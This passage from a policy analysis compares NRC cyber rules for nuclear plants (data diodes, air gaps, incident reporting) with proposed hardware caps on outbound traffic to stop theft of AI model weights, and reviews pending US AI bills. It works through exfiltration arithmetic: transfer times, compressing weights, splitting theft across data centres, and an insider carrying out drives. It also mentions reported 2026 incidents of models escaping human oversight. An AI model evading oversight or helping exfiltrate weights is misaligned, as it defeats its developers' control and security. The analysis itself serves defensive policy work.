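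The summary does not mention one-way devices. The NRC probably does not regard them as general good practice, since it recommends data diodes in DG-5103, released the same day. The cuts would still weaken the case for buying a diode if they removed some of the requirements from which diodes are exempt, because a firewall would then take less work.

#### Reporting cyber attacks

The NRC would also end its separate system for reporting cyber events, which dates from 2015. Licensees would report an attack through the ordinary channels for safety or security events, depending on what it affected. The agency notes that no licensee has ever reported an event under the 2015 provisions.

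The NRC says licensees have reported incidents through the ordinary channels instead of under the 2015 rule. The absence of reports under that rule therefore does not show that plants had no cyber incidents, or that the clean record the NRC described to Markey in 2017 has continued. Finding out how well diodes and other protections had worked would require searching the other reports for events with a digital cause.

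The proposal might also leave fewer reports to find. The NRC would stop requiring licensees to submit written follow-up reports after certain security events, and would rely on its own inspectors to document them. If a cyber attack on a plant's alarms were one of these events, the licensee would presumably not have to write a follow-up report on it.

#### From standalone computers to networks

The proposal would also change how licensees handle "safeguards information", the NRC's term for sensitive but unclassified details of how plants are protected. Licensees must currently keep it on standalone computers. The proposal would let staff view it from networked computers, using software that displays documents from a central system without storing them on the user's machine. The central system would have to meet NIST's security controls for sensitive government information.

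The NRC considers the present restriction out of proportion to the threat and a heavy burden, especially for companies trying to design security into new reactors. It also says cyber security has matured since it wrote the rule. These arguments are reasonable, but this change is the proposal's clearest case of software replacing an air gap.

The proposal would also relax the NRC's control over encryption products. The agency now must approve the encryption that licensees use to transmit safeguards information. Under the proposal, licensees could use commercial products without NRC approval if they meet a federal encryption standard.

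### The savings and the state of the rule

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save $561 million over 30 years at a 7% discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3%. This is equivalent to about $45 million to $52 million a year, and nearly all of it would go to the industry. These figures also cover drug testing, staff fatigue rules, spent fuel storage and physical security, and the NRC does not give a separate amount for cyber security in its summary.

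The rule was still a proposal in early November 2026. On 28 October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the executive order. That measure lets applicants use test data from government reactor programmes. A rule on licensing hearings followed two days later, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported.

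### The dispute over security

The NRC argues that a plant should spend its effort where an attack could do serious harm. It believes the changes would remove unnecessary work while still providing reasonable assurance of safety and security. This is a fair argument for cyber security, particularly for small reactors with little radioactive material or with strong passive protection. Applying a large plant's controls to every computer in such a reactor would add cost without much benefit to the public.

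Lyman (2026), director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, takes the opposite view of the agency's direction. The paper's title, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, compares the NRC's present approach to security with its approach before the 2001 attacks. The comparison does not fit the cyber rules well, because the NRC issued its first cyber order in 2002 and every operating plant would still have an enforceable cyber programme after the proposed changes.

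It fits the provisions on physical security and staff better. The NRC would allow three years instead of two between audits of plants' programmes for screening people with access, and two years instead of one for contractors' programmes. It would also stop requiring periodic credit checks on employees and annual reviews by supervisors who already see the employee often enough to judge their behaviour. The agency argues that criminal record checks and everyday observation are better ways to notice a problem.

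These rules affect cyber security, although they are not cyber rules. In DG-5103, the NRC states that the network architecture depends on procedures to guard against insiders, and it tells licensees to coordinate their cyber plans with their insider programmes. Each proposed cut to staff screening may be justified, but the NRC would be making the cuts while asking new plants to rely more on passive barriers that a trusted insider can bypass.

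## What the precedent offers for AI companies' outbound links

A power plant's data diode lets readings out and keeps commands from getting in. The owner of an advanced AI model worries instead about data getting out, because a thief steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, by sending out the files that contain them. A diode installed the way power plants install it would still let those files out.

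The diode would still prevent an outsider from logging in through it or sending instructions to malicious code inside, the same limit a diode would have put on Havex. But a program or an employee already inside could send the weights out through the diode without needing a reply.

### How long a theft would take

A model with 500 billion parameters (the individual weights), each stored in two bytes, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An outward diode running at 1 gigabit per second would carry the files out in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. To make the theft take a year, the owner would have to cap the link at about 254 kilobits per second, roughly one four-thousandth of the 1 gigabit rate.

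A thief may not need all 16 bits of each parameter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work which found that compression to about 1 bit per parameter is likely feasible, assuming the thief can retrain the model afterwards. The table shows how this would change the transfer times.

| Speed of the outbound link | Full weights (1 terabyte) | Compressed to 1 bit per parameter |
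|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 weeks | 6 days |
| 254 kilobits per second | 1 year | 23 days |
| 16 kilobits per second | 16 years | 1 year |

These times assume that the thief can use only one link. A limit works only if it covers every output connection at every place the weights are stored, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out. If a company kept copies at ten data centres and capped each at 254 kilobits per second, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about five weeks.

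A company that expects to stop a theft quickly can allow a faster link. If its staff could reliably notice and stop a theft within a week, a cap of 13 megabits per second would protect the full weights, and a cap of about 0.8 megabits per second would protect the compressed version. But choosing the cap requires estimates of how far the weights can be compressed and how soon somebody will notice a theft, which a diode that blocks a direction completely does not require.

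### Why the company cannot simply close the link

A company that sells access to a model must send the model's answers out to customers. Suppose each customer receives 50 tokens per second (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters on average). Uncompressed, that is 1,600 bits per second, so a link capped at 254 kilobits per second could serve about 160 customers at once. Serving a million customers at once would take 1.6 gigabits per second, and a link that fast could send out the model's full weights in under an hour and a half.

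Compression can help the defender too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a company that compresses its answers can set a tighter cap without cutting off customers. Shrinking the text to an eighth of its size would let the same link serve nearly 1,300 people, which is still far too few for a popular product.

A company can also restrict what the outgoing traffic contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves the server to a request that came in. A thief would then need an outside accomplice to keep sending requests, and the company could check its customers' identities and watch for unusual patterns. These measures rely on software and staff, as do the firewall rules that nuclear plants could avoid by buying a diode.

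Even legitimate answers can reveal something about the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) cites research in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design by querying it over time. Someone can also train a new model on the model's answers. A cap slows both methods but does not distinguish such an attacker from a heavy user.

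### Slower links, inward diodes and separate networks

Researchers had proposed limits on outbound data by 2024. That year Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research institute RAND that defined five security levels for AI companies. The fifth is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for that fifth level. The design places "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the computers that handle the weights directly, inside an air-gapped company network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives. Staff can save bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave first, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the answer.

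Thiergart and colleagues call these limits "deterministic throughput caps". The Nuclear Energy Institute also described data diodes and air gaps as "deterministic" in 2010. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set any speeds, because the right speed depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. They acknowledge that the method fails if the weights are not much larger than the output the company needs to send.

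A company could build such a cap from a one-way link whose transmitter physically cannot run faster than 115,200 bits per second, the top speed of a traditional PC serial port. At that speed, a terabyte would take about 2.2 years to send. An inspector could check the speed by timing a test file, but tracing one fibre would no longer be enough, because the cap applies to the total across all links.

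An inward-pointing diode would suit a research network that takes in training data and sends nothing back. OPSWAT already advertises its one-way products for moving AI training datasets into isolated environments. Researchers would have to work inside the secure area, and the company would have to carry a finished model out by hand before selling access to it. The diode would also let in harmful data. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide an attack in training data, and that the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated one.

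The company could keep its most advanced models on that closed network and put only the models it sells on a separate serving network. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the models' value to come from doing AI research inside the company, which would reduce the commercial loss from keeping them on a closed network. The closed network would not protect the models on the serving network.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that use one-way diodes and strictly separated systems. RAND believes companies could build them today with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software make them impractical for general use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a less drastic design, in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to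 a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the customer.

An outbound link is only one way a model can be stolen. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, counts 38 attack vectors in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular also says the report strongly recommends confidential computing at the two highest levels. This technology isolates data while a chip is using it, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer cannot read the weights. A cap also would not protect the ideas behind a model, which RAND notes in a separate report can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen.

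### What AI companies have adopted

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put some of this into practice in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for the company's new model, Claude Opus 4. The controls limit the rate of outbound traffic from the places where model weights are stored, and security systems can block a transfer if they detect unusual bandwidth use. The announcement gives no figure for the limit and does not mention diodes.

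The company had not yet reached its goal of a limit low enough to make it very difficult for an attacker to get the weights out before anyone noticed. In the accompanying report, Anthropic admitted that its first implementation of the whole package would "almost certainly not be perfect". Setting the limits had an early benefit because it required staff to find out how data was leaving the company's systems. Nuclear licensees had to do similar work when they traced their plants' connections.

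These protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the company meets even the standard in its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy covers attackers such as organised criminals and corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders. An NRC inspector could settle a comparable dispute about a nuclear plant by checking the network against the approved plan.

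OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, but this does not commit either company to adopting it. The group behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to.

Official guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), published as a first draft in July, identifies security gaps and gives basic recommendations.

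### How the regulatory conditions compare

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied nuclear regulation and NERC CIP, among other systems, for lessons about AI security. It cautions against copying any of them and found too little public data on security results to say which works best. The history of data diodes at power plants suggests six conditions that made the rules effective, few of which AI companies meet so far.

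A nuclear plant cannot run without a licence, and the NRC can suspend or revoke it. AI developers have no equivalent licence to lose. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the Trump administration already operates something like an approval process for new models. But a thief can steal a model as soon as the company has trained it, so approval before release comes late. The grid standards show that a regulator can manage without licences if it can impose fines. They were voluntary until the 2005 law, and Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow them.

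The NRC also had inspectors who could visit each plant. The nearest federal body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that a requirement to approve new models would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. It puts the number of leading AI companies at roughly five. There were 61 operating nuclear plants in 2017, so a small team of specialists could probably inspect all the AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups that signed its letter to the Senate say that neither lawmakers nor the public can currently tell whether companies keep their security commitments.

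Another condition is that the system changes slowly enough for a regulator to write rules about it, and AI companies' systems do not meet it. A plant's turbine produces much the same measurements every year, and engineers know which computers need them. An AI company may change its models, data centres and number of customers within months. Mitch and colleagues describe security standards for the AI industry as underdeveloped, and list limits on outbound data among the measures that existing standards do not cover.

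For nuclear plants, regulators and companies can judge a design against an agreed worst case, a release of radiation above a stated dose. Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little precedent for serious harm to society from a security failure at an AI company, so policy would depend on how dangerous people believed the models to be. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation cites incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models escaped human oversight, but those differ from the theft of weights. A regulator could avoid some of the argument over how dangerous models are by defining the worst case as a complete copy of the weights leaving the company. That is measurable, though people would still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

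Many electric utilities can ask a state commission to let them recover the cost of compliance through their customers' rates, though plants that sell power in competitive markets cannot. AI companies have no such arrangement. They could easily afford the hardware, but slower research and fewer customers per data centre would be larger burdens. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies in a race may expect security to make them fall behind. A rule for all American developers would remove their worry about falling behind each other, but not about falling behind competitors in China.

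The last condition, that products are already on the market, is partly met. Companies can buy data diodes today from vendors with decades of experience with them. It is less clear whether they can buy a tested hardware cap on a large AI data centre's outbound traffic. Mitch and colleagues call for pilot programmes, and Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips lack some of the security features their design needs.

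### The three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on the most advanced AI models. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set safety standards; can limit how fast capabilities grow |
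| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement in any of the three for diodes, bandwidth caps or other network hardware. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), from the news service Ripon Advance, lists the contents of the original FRONTIER Act from July, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but does not mention network hardware either.

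The bills could supply some of the missing conditions. The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence. The SAFE AI Act would put government staff inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally, which is early enough to matter for theft. But people who test a model's behaviour may not know how to trace a data centre's outbound connections. A regulator could perhaps limit outbound data in its safety standards if the final law defined safety broadly enough to include theft.

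Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the pace of AI. Nuclear plants had more than twice as long to protect their network boundaries. The NRC published its cyber rule in March 2009, and the plants had until the end of 2012.

### An outcome rule with approved plans

Mitch and colleagues sketch a law that resembles the nuclear rule. Developers of the largest models would have to stop sophisticated state attackers from "gaining unauthorized access to, exfiltrating, or tampering with model weights", but could choose how. They would submit a security plan, which government staff would review and then check through inspections. A company that refused to correct critical failures could face penalties starting at $10 million.

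The proposal does not say how such a rule would treat an outbound link. If the regulator followed the 2010 nuclear guidance, it would name a hardware cap as one acceptable method and let a company that used one describe it briefly. The company would state the size of its smallest usable copy of the weights, the number of links and the time it needs to detect a theft. A company that relied on software limits would have to list its rules, test them after every change and review them every few months. The plan would be binding once approved, as it is at nuclear plants.

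This arrangement would give companies a reason to choose hardware without forcing it on those that had something better. It would also require a regulator able to judge the choice. Mitch and colleagues warn that flexible rules allow companies to underinvest unless someone reviews their plans carefully, and that sufficient security is partly a matter of opinion. A reviewer of a nuclear plan could accept one line about a diode because everyone agreed on what a diode did, but there is no such agreement on how far a thief can compress a model.

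A more serious difficulty is that a binding plan goes out of date. An AI company that gained customers would have to raise its cap and would need permission each time, as a nuclear licensee does when it wants to weaken its plan. A new compression method could also make an approved cap too generous. The regulator could handle this by approving a formula instead of a speed and requiring the company to recalculate the cap whenever the model, the traffic or the best known compression changed.

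The regulator would also need to know whether the rule worked, and, as with nuclear plants, the evidence would depend on what companies detected and reported. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes bringing AI data centres under a coming federal rule on reporting cyber incidents, or requiring reports from companies that sell to the government. Reports would help with failed attempts and thefts that someone noticed, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a successful theft may go unnoticed and unreported.

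### A standard that lifts duties

Another approach is to adapt the grid standards, in which NERC excused medium-impact systems from many requirements if they had no two-way routable link to the outside. An AI regulator could likewise excuse data centres from certain duties if they had no "fast outbound connection". It could define that as any set of links that could together carry a complete copy of the weights, compressed as far as the regulator thinks feasible, in less than a year.

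A similar exemption would offer AI companies little today because they have few security requirements to avoid. A utility that installed a diode avoided 35 requirement parts because NERC had already imposed them. Congress or a regulator would first have to create demanding security rules for AI companies, and the exemption would become valuable only once someone enforced them.

Choosing which duties to waive would also be difficult. Most of the CIP requirements that a diode removes concern staff or physical security. Waiving the same duties at an AI company would be a mistake, because having an employee carry out a drive is one of the best ways around a cap. The exemption could safely cover only tasks that the cap makes less necessary, such as approving every change to a firewall's outbound rules. It should not cover monitoring inside the network, since a slow theft gives the company time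 to respond only if somebody is watching. An exemption this narrow might be too small a reward to persuade a company to slow its links.

Companies would also look for ways to meet the definition cheaply, as utilities did with serial converters and divided control systems. A developer might split a model's weights between several sites and count the links at each site separately, even though an intruder could collect the pieces. A definition based on the total for all sites would prevent this, but an inspector would then have to examine the whole company's network instead of one boundary.

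Finally, the exemption would do little for the data centres that serve the public because, like the grid's control centres, they need traffic in both directions. A company could slow or close the outbound link of its research network to qualify for the exemption, but it might do so anyway to protect its most valuable models. Its serving network would keep its fast connection and remain subject to all the rule's other duties, which would be the rule's only protection for the weights there.
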